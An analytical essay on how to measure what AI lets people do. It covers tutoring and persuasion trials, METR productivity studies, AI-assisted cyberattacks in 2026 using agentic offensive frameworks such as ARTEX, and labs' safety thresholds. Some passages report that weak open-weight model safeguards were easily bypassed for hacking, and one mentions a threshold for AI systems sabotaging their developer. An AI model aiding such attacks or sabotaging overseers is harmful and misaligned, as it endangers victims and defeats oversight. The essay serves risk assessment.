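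Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam because they had used the plain chat as a "crutch", copying answers they should have worked out. The data fit this explanation. If the chat had instead harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, they should have done worst on exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong, but its errors of logic, by far the most common kind, made no clear difference. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial didn't measure how long the harm lasted.

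In Davis's terms, the plain chat *allowed* students to get the answer, and the tutor was meant to *refuse*.

### When tutors help and when they don't

Hints are not a general solution. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. They randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had chosen. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act as a tutor.

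In a comparison of sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students. Almost three quarters of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

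The trial had many students but few instructors, so a few strict graders among the 15 instructors with the tutor could account for part of the difference. The estimate across all courses, 0.29 standard deviations, is less certain than the one for matched sections. Quizzes and assignments often count towards the grade, so students may also have lost marks by not handing work in, whether or not they learned less. Students in the other sections could presumably use ChatGPT anyway, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official tutor rather than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

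Fischer, Rau and Rilke found the opposite in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, an experiment with 334 university students preparing for a test. An AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who had it for the whole 25-minute session did better than those who had to read by themselves for the first ten minutes. The results may differ from those of the Turkish trial because these students were trying to understand a textbook, so there was no set of answers to copy. The session was also short, which left little time for good or bad habits to form.

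*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year experiment with Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy. Nearly all students tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The students' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Liu had more encouraging results from a study of younger students. About 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona had access to a mathematics tutor called Goblins, which could speak to them through a cartoon version of their teacher. Half solved at least two problems a week with it, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar students who used it less or not at all. But nobody assigned students to use it more, so those who did might have been keener and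 scored higher even without it.

### Doing a task and learning to do it

The Turkish students could solve problems with GPT-4 that they could not solve without it an hour later. They had gained an affordance, which lasts only while a person has the system, but not a learned ability that they would keep.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues looked for the same split among adults. They asked consultants at BCG, most of whom reported no coding experience, to attempt data science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. One group had ChatGPT and brief training in it, while the other had training in public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

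With ChatGPT, the consultants scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who already had some coding skills did as well as professional data scientists on coding and statistics. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The group that had used it did no better on these, and was worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

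People often overstate this result slightly. The control group had practised on the same tasks by other means, so the trial shows that people with ChatGPT learned no more than people without it, not that they learned nothing. Each person spent at most three hours on the tasks, which is very little time to learn data science. Many also dropped out. The abstract gives the number of consultants as 573, but the paper also describes a trial with 986, of whom only 487 handed in work. If one group had a higher dropout rate than the other, the comparison could be inaccurate.

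The difference between an affordance and a learned ability matters for judging risk because closing an account removes only the affordance. A fraudster who can write working code only with a chatbot's help loses that power when the company shuts him out, but he keeps it if months of use have taught him to code. The results for students and consultants suggest that quick help with a task often teaches people little, so cutting off access may reduce what they can do more than one would expect. Fischer's students, who used the tutor because they wanted to learn, did retain something. The distinction matters less for open-weight models, since nobody can revoke access to them.

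The same difference also creates a risk for honest users. A student who performed below the control group once the chat was removed was worse off for having used it, but an assessor who measured only assisted performance would have recorded a large benefit.

### How much of persuasion comes from the model

When a persuasion trial is used to judge risk, the user is the campaigner who sets up the chatbot, and the affordance is changing other people's minds. The participants are the campaigner's targets, though they are easily mistaken for the users.

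In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models set up to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no such conversation.

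Several changes made the models more persuasive. The table gives each effect in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 for GPT-4o, 3.6 for GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different further training | 3.5 |
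| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the target | 0.4 |

The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. When the researchers combined the most effective choices, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

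Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than what people did with a model after its initial training. Adding the reply-picking step to a small open model that can run on a laptop made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaigner could therefore get much of the persuasive effect without access to the best models, and testing the small model as released would not have shown this.

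The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be why it was more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. It seems more likely that a model runs out of true claims when it has to produce 25 in nine minutes.

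All these participants had agreed to take part for pay, whereas voters can leave a conversation whenever they like. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) relays the researchers' warning that people may not want long, demanding conversations about politics. Participants did stay for much longer than the two turns required for payment, but an experiment with recruited participants can't show how large an audience a campaigner would get.

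Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared newer models with an ordinary campaign advertisement. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, and the advertisement, a video of 30 to 60 seconds, raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had an advantage because the conversations typically ran to seven turns and contained far more words than a one-minute video could. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards and covered only two issues.

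Their most useful finding is that a prompt that works best for one model can work poorly for another. They reused the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, and overall it made no difference. In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. That drop is probably real, because an earlier OpenAI model had also become less persuasive with this prompt in the first experiment. Claude and Grok seemed to do slightly better with it, though by less than the margin of error. An assessor who tries a single prompt on every model may therefore rank them wrongly.

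### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR's best-known trial is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. A negative number means people finished faster with AI.

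| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 newcomers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer estimates is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks they understate the benefit. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code that could do much of a task alone, and some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him two hours with AI and 20 without it.

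A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back a few tasks on which AI would save them many hours. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 20, but if she leaves out the tenth task, the trial finds no effect.

The pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers started another task while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the first one had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. It is now redesigning the study.

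Between the two trials, models improved, people learned to use them, and the interface changed from an assistant inside a code editor to an agent that works by itself. Any of these changes could have turned a loss into a gain, so the two results together don't show that the first trial was wrong. The trials also don't separate the effects of these changes.

Other methods give larger estimates but have weaker controls. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard for a small dataset. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them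 and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Even the medians deserve some doubt, given how badly the developers of 2025 misjudged their own speed and the Turkish students misjudged their learning.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, started from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. He used a standard economic model in which a researcher's output *Y* depends on code *C* and everything else *O*:

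*Y* = *C*^β × *O*^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8^β, or about 2.8 when β is one half. Kwa found that the result hardly changes if one assumes that code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work.

The estimate changes much more if the eightfold figure is inflated. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and output rises about 2.1-fold. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, and he notes that some colleagues disagree. The estimate has no comparison group, so it depends on assuming that more code means more research.

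### Predicting users' results from a model's score

In the health trial, Bean and colleagues tested whether a model's exam score predicts how well its users do. They took 236 questions from a standard medical exam, covering the same conditions as the trial's ten cases, and compared each model's score with its users' results on each case. The scores and the users' results were largely unrelated. For several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right.

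The researchers also replaced the participants with another AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did well on different cases. When choosing a course of action, they usually gave either ten right answers out of ten or none. This supports Anthropic's doubts about using simulated voters to test influence campaigns, and means evaluators can't yet close the sociotechnical gap by simulating people.

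A comparison of three models on ten cases can't show that scores never matter, especially since all three did well alone, which left little room for a better model to improve users' results. But studies in other fields also found no clear benefit from higher-scoring models. In the persuasion experiments by Chen and colleagues, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in the second round, although its developer had reported a score on Humanity's Last Exam about twice that of OpenAI's o3. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between students with GPT-4 and students with the weaker GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that coursework rarely required the newer model's additional abilities.

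Splitting a user's success into *m*, *h* and *c* again helps explain why. In the health trial, *h*, the chance that people used the model's good work properly, was at most 34.5 / 94.9, or about 36%. Raising *m*, the model's own success rate, from 95% to 100% would have added less than two percentage points to the users' results. Asking people better questions, or showing them one likely condition instead of a list, might have added far more.

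Testing a model alone can also underestimate what people can do with it. ChatGPT could not solve the consultants' tasks alone, but with its help, consultants who knew some coding matched the data scientists on two of them. An assessor who had seen only the model's failures might have ruled out that affordance. A low score is therefore reassuring only when users can't do the steps the model fails at themselves.

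Model test scores should become more informative where agents take over the user's part of a task. An agent can do nearly all the work of fixing a well-described software bug, for example. The shift to agents spoiled METR's trial, but it may also make model tests a better guide to what programmers can do with AI.

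## Evidence from systems in use

Trials can't show how many people would attempt a task unprompted, or what else they would do with a system, so assessors also have to look at systems that people already use. There, they have no control group, because access to AI is not randomly assigned among criminals.

### Misuse reports, incident counts and usage logs

Companies that run a model on their own servers can look for abuse, close the accounts responsible and publish what they found. In an August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described someone who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not write or repair the ransomware's core parts without Claude. Few published cases come so close to documenting an affordance, because the report describes the action, the user and what the user apparently couldn't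 do alone. However, Anthropic inferred the last of these from the conversations, and the seller might have managed with a rival company's model.

An AI company's misuse report covers only the accounts the company caught. It leaves out people who hid their purpose well and anyone who used an open-weight model. The count depends on how well the company detects abuse. If 1,000 accounts are abusive and the company catches 5% of them, it reports 50. If better detectors catch 10%, it reports 100, though there is no more abuse than before. Stricter safeguards may drive criminals to open-weight models, in which case the company would report less misuse while the total stayed the same.

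Incident and crime statistics count the harm that victims notice and report, whichever tool the attacker used. They leave out failed attempts and undiscovered break-ins. Investigators often have to infer from an attacker's speed and persistence that AI was involved. Even a perfect count of successful attacks would give only the product of the number of attempts, *n*, and the success rate, *s*, so it couldn't show which of the two had risen.

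Usage logs cover everything customers ask of a hosted model, most of which is harmless. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, which uses AI to sort conversations by subject so that staff can study patterns without reading every conversation. It exposed a network of accounts that were mass-producing spam to manipulate search results, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that an analyst who can see many requests is better placed to judge intent than a model answering one.

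But a log covers only the conversation. It can record that the tenant got a letter about his deposit, but not whether the landlord paid or what the tenant would have written without the chatbot. Outsiders can rarely check a company's interpretation of its logs, because only the company has them.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September 2026, software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had just predicted such a rise.

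Two months later, on November 24, the centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), in which three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They attributed it to *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs originally written for authorised security testing that let an AI model work through an attack with little human direction. The officials, quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), said attackers could now work fast, persistently and at low cost by combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

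The FBI followed with a warning on December 5. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that campaigns had been running since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not identify the affected agencies or announce any arrests. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of news coverage, adds that the bureau gave no incident count. The warning is good evidence that the attacks were widespread, but it can't show how much more common they had become.

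Japan has some of the best figures, because businesses there report data leaks to a privacy regulator. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between April 1 and October 16. Of these, 830 came in the first 16 days of October and 303 in September, which leaves 961 for April to August, or about 192 a month.

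| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about eight times the rate in spring and summer. Before the autumn surge, the rate had already nearly doubled from the previous year. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

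One attack can lead to many reports. If an attacker breaks into a supplier with 50 clients, the regulator may receive 50. Breaches through outside suppliers, such as companies that send out email for others, are also surging in Japan, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026). The number of attacks could therefore have risen by much less than a factor of eight. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI powered many of the attacks, but the regulator's totals can't show how many because the reports don't cover the attackers' tools.

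Figures from the security industry vary a lot. Reuters surveyed 16 companies, most of which help victims after a break-in, for *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026). The comparisons below are with October 2025.

| Company | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% |
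| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, with severe ones level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents flat |

Some companies counted calls for help instead, and those counts are less reliable in a month like this one. On October 29 alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Each of them presumably called another company, and perhaps a third, so a shortage of investigators makes calls rise faster than break-ins. GuidePoint Security's fivefold increase is less likely to be inflated this way because it covers only regular customers. All these companies also sell protection against the attacks they counted, so they stand to gain from reporting an increase, which makes the two flat results more persuasive.

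Break-ins almost certainly rose sharply, but it is less certain how much of the rise AI caused. The spread of the best-known framework, ARTEX, an open-source program released in July, doesn't match the Japanese figures very well. Judging by a count of control panels visible on the internet, roughly three quarters of the ARTEX installations found by late November first appeared after the Japanese count had ended. A few early users could still have done a great deal of damage, since one campaign alone targeted over 200 organisations, and there were other frameworks. But ordinary causes may have contributed too, such as newly disclosed flaws, or victims looking harder for break-ins because hacking was in the news.

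### New actions, more attempts or wider access

NCSC officials seem to contradict themselves on whether attackers can do anything new. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes them as saying that the tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker, and then that the frameworks have contributed to "an uplift in capability".

Both statements can be true, because the first is about techniques and the second is about what an attacker can get done. A burglar who can pick a lock can open any door of that type, but not every such door in a city in one night. If a machine tries every door for him, the same technique lets him do something that was previously out of reach. Whether this counts as a new affordance depends on how narrowly we define the action. Breaking into a badly maintained server was already possible, but looking for a way into 200 organisations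 at once, cheaply and without a large team, is new for nearly everyone.

The evidence is strongest that existing attackers are making more attempts. CrowdStrike, a security company, told a conference in November that it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. Rapid7's count of severe incidents has stayed level, which also fits, because easily automated attempts would mostly succeed against weak targets and add mostly minor break-ins. Attackers still have to do some of the work themselves. Claims Journal reports that when an American company tried to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait. Collecting money had evidently not become as easy as breaking in, so losses may have grown more slowly than break-ins did.

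Much less is known about wider access, meaning attacks by people who couldn't or wouldn't have tried before. Johnson reports one case in which an attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions and it found a way in within 90 minutes. This suggests an attack no longer needs much skill, but an expert in a hurry might have given the same instructions. There are enough ARTEX installations for thousands to belong to newcomers, but many belong to researchers and authorised testers. Arrests would eventually identify some attackers, but those who get caught are probably the least skilled.

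Attackers mostly did not need the best models. CrowdStrike's analyst said that older open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have safeguards that are easy to overcome, and that a good framework made these models powerful for skilled users. An assessor who tested only the newest model from each leading company would have missed this danger. Testing DeepSeek's model by itself might also have missed it, because much of the improvement came from the software around the model.

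Constantin reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) that the FBI wants organisations to contain attacks automatically and have a person approve payments. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, as do the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried to influence who would benefit first from Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it withheld the model from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. This limited the affordance to those organisations without changing the model's capabilities.

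The head start matters most if the model is much better than what attackers already have. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

A model's ability to find flaws is harder to judge than its ability to exploit them. Suppose a company searches its code with a new model and discovers 200 flaws. An older model might have found 180 of them with the same money and time. To separate the new model's contribution from the extra effort, an evaluator has to give both models the same code and budget. To test exploitation, the evaluator only has to start with a known flaw and check whether the attack works.

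Epoch AI's result affects the case for a restricted release. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers need to find and exploit them. If Mythos Preview improved mostly at exploiting flaws, keeping it from attackers probably did more good than giving it to defenders. A working exploit can still help defenders persuade a software maker that a flaw is urgent. A seven-month lead is also temporary. If other models kept to the trend, they would have reached the same level by about November.

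The autumn attacks can't show whether Glasswing worked. It may well have prevented some attacks, but prevented attacks don't appear in any statistics. The attacks that did happen used cheap models to exploit known weaknesses, which Glasswing would not have stopped. Even after a software maker fixes a flaw, each machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch. A programme that helps a few large organisations find flaws does nothing for a small company two years behind on its updates, unless someone also makes updating easier.

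### Nudification apps and the effect of packaging

"Nudification" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, so users don't need the Photoshop skills that such pictures once required.

An early one, DeepNude, appeared in 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days after a public outcry, but copies continued to circulate. In 2020 Sensity, a company that tracks manipulated images, concluded that the Telegram bot in Kapoor and colleagues' example probably ran on a version of the same software.

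Later nudification services relied on open-weight image models. Running such a model at home takes a suitable computer, some technical knowledge and patience, whereas a nudification site only requires the user to upload a picture and pay. In *A Revealing Picture* (2023), the network analysis company Graphika counted 34 providers whose websites had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, he said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

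Visits are a poor measure of harm, because some visitors make no images and others make images of many people. Surveys measure it more directly. Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 13% knew someone it had happened to. The true share of victims may be higher, since people can't report an image they don't know about. A single survey also can't show how fast the problem is growing.

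Still, the cause of harm is much clearer with nudification apps than with cyberattacks. The apps do one thing, the picture they make is itself the harm, and AI is known to be involved.

No test of the underlying image model would have picked up the change, because the model can do the same things before and after somebody builds a website around it. In Davis's terms, the website greatly reduced the *dexterity* users needed, and its advertising may have increased the *legitimacy* by presenting abuse as an ordinary paid service. ARTEX similarly let people use existing models for something that previously took expertise. To catch such changes, assessors have to keep looking at what other people build on a model after its release. Regulators can act against the products built on a model even when the model itself can no longer be recalled, as the EU has done with its new ban on nudification apps.

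### What a developer can take back

The developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it and later withdraw their access. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either once the weights are released. Services built on open-weight models, such as most nudification sites, are an intermediate case, because the service's operator can monitor users and block them but the model's developer can't.

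| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Website built on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor use | The developer | Only whoever runs each copy | The site's operator, who profits from the use |
| Stopping one user | The developer closes the account, though the user may open another or buy resold access | Nobody can do it remotely | The operator can, but has little reason to |
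| Withdrawing it from everyone | The developer switches it off | The developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies still work | Courts, hosting companies and payment firms can shut it down |
| What remains afterwards | What users have already made or learned | The whole model, including versions without safeguards | The model, from which someone can build another site |

ARTEX shows how little a withdrawal can achieve once copies exist. Its developer removed the code from GitHub, a site for sharing software, on October 8, and an English translation appeared there the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers searching the public internet between June 1 and November 24 found 8,427 of the program's control panels. Of these, 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Fewer than ten new panels appeared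 each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after October 8.

The researchers counted internet addresses, so these figures include a panel twice if it moved to a new address. Half of the panels were reachable for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, gives a much lower figure of 1,465 machines for early November, partly because it is a count at one time rather than a running total. Nobody knows how fast ARTEX would have spread if its developer had left it up. The removal didn't stop the spread, but it may have slowed it a little or drawn attention to ARTEX.

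ARTEX is software that directs a separate AI model. If an attacker connects it to a hosted model, the company running that model can still detect the traffic and close the account, but there is no account to close if he runs an open-weight model on his own machine. The release of ARTEX can't be undone, so whether anyone has even partial control over its use depends on how the model's developer released the model.

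Hosted models are still not safe by default. Companies may monitor their users badly, and there is a trade in resold access because some attackers do get in. Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy somewhat, while running an open-weight model on a personal computer fully preserves it. But a developer that underestimates the danger of a hosted model can quickly correct the mistake, whereas with an open-weight model it can only help others defend themselves.

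### When waiting for evidence is too dangerous

The obvious objection to relying on observation is that somebody has to suffer the harm first. Societies can recover from a wave of break-ins and learn from it, but they may not be able to do so after an engineered pandemic. A developer that waited for incidents before adding biological safeguards would therefore be risking other people's lives.

A clean record is also much weaker evidence than it feels like. Suppose that catastrophic attacks occur at random, at a steady average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is

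P(no attacks) = e^(−λ*T*)

The probability of seeing no attacks falls to 5% when the expected number, λ*T*, is about 3. Three years without an attack would therefore let us rule out only an average rate above one a year, at the usual 95% level. Ruling out a rate above one a century would take 300 years without an attack, and the technology would have changed beyond recognition long before then.

The objection is right about rare disasters, which is a good reason to keep testing models before release. But those tests depend on a threat model, which consists largely of guesses about people. Assessors can correct those guesses by observing systems in use, without waiting for the worst case. In 2024 it was reasonable to assume that defenders' better access to the best tools would protect them from automated hacking. Events in the autumn of 2026 showed that attackers could do a lot of damage with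 second-rate models, because so many defenders had not repaired flaws they could have known about.

These lessons may apply only partly to biology. A hacker can try hundreds of targets in an afternoon, at almost no cost and from another country. Someone growing a pathogen has to buy materials, work by hand and risk infection, so cheap models and free software should increase the number of attempts far less than in hacking. People who want to steal money also differ from the few who want to kill at random. The most relevant evidence would be the biological requests that developers' filters already block. If most came from students with homework, the filters could probably be narrower. If trained biologists kept asking for the one step they couldn't do, the threat model should focus on them.

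## Affordances in company safety policies and in law

Some safety rules apply once a model has a certain property, such as having been trained with a given amount of computation. Others apply once a product lets people do a certain thing, whatever model it runs on. The best-known company policies mix the two approaches. Their thresholds mostly describe what people could do with a model's help, but the companies decide whether a model has reached one largely by testing the model itself.

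### Thresholds that name a user

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its lower weapons threshold, CB-1, depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold, High, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they would otherwise have. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets its threshold at the point where a model's help to people with low or medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale.

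| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | How much help is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, new weapons (July 2026 wording) | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Doing without one of a few hundred leading specialists |
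| OpenAI, known weapons | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | As much as a very good mid-career engineer would give as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind, known and new weapons | People with low or medium resources | Not stated | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

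OpenAI's threshold for known weapons is close to a testable claim about an affordance, because it specifies an action, a group of users and a baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold covers more of what matters, because it is based on expected harm, which also depends on the number of attempts and the damage they do. But nobody can measure expected harm before a release, so testers have to measure what the model can do instead.

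OpenAI also falls back on testing the model itself, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. In its framework, OpenAI says it now releases models so often that it needs tests it can repeat quickly, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests are valid. That is sensible if the deeper studies happen. The laboratory trial with novices suggests how far the results of quick tests and deeper studies can differ.

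One threshold in Anthropic's policy, however, depends partly on the AI's own affordances. It concerns AI systems that might sabotage their own developer's work, and it applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". The same model without such access would not meet the threshold. Anthropic lists it in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold".

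### A threshold that many models had already crossed

In April 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold, for new weapons, also used the phrase "significantly help" and applied to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that on "a very literal reading" this model and many others already significantly helped such groups by making them more productive in general. A program that summarises papers and repairs code will help a weapons team just as it helps any other laboratory.

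Anthropic thought this reading missed the danger it had in mind, a step change like having a world-leading expert always on call. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold in that sense. Anthropic probably intended this meaning all along, but it explained it in the same document where it announced that the model was below the threshold, and outsiders had no way to hold it to the earlier wording.

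If a threshold names the users but not what they must become able to do, almost any useful tool crosses it, because even slight assistance is "help." Somebody then has to decide which help counts. In the deposit letter example, a chatbot that corrects the tenant's spelling has helped him but hasn't given him the ability to recover his money.

Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on May 26, making the test of how much help counts stricter. The July version specifies the team, the 2023 baseline and the whole job the team must be able to complete, from designing a weapon to spreading it. The revision also lowered the harm required, from potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse.

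The lower threshold still has the old phrase, which matters less because Anthropic applies the corresponding safeguards anyway.

The response to a model crossing a threshold depends much more on the deployed system. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the model. This standard concerns what people can do, so a developer can meet it with safeguards even if the model stays as capable. But it is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but says it can't guarantee that it will.

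According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, Anthropic makes a firmer but narrower promise to keep at least its existing protections, such as filters, access controls and security, whatever its competitors do. A company could keep such a promise while its products became more useful to attackers, if the attackers improved faster than the filters.

### A safety policy as an artefact

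Coggins, Saeri and their co-authors used affordance theory differently, asking what OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the people who run OpenAI do. They treated the document as an artefact, like Davis's fence or coffee machine, and applied her mechanisms and conditions framework to it.

They first compared the risks that the document singles out with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. Then they took clauses about three decision-makers (the chief executive or his delegate, an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee) and gave each clause one of Davis's verbs.

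| Decision-maker | Clause | Verb chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Appoints the members of the advisory group | *Requests* that he alone decide who evaluates risks |
| Chief executive | Can approve or reject the group's recommendations | *Allows* him to reject safety advice |
| Advisory group | Has no power to "filibuster" | *Refuses* it any means of blocking a decision |
| Advisory group | Should keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" | *Requests* mild recommendations |
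| Board | May reverse a decision | *Requests* intervention when necessary |

They reached three findings:

1. The framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. It prioritises weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, and gives no priority for evaluation to 21 of the 24 categories.
2. It encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
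3. It allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The table is the best part of the analysis because it shows that a single clause can give power to one person and take it from another. The clause that prevents the advisory group from blocking a decision also lets the chief executive ignore the group. Readers who ask only whether the policy is strict would miss this.

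The verbs are less convincing for the risks. For most of the 24 categories, the paper concludes that the framework "allows" evaluation, but a document that never mentions a risk also allows its evaluation. The paper also doesn't describe any check on whether other readers would choose the same verbs.

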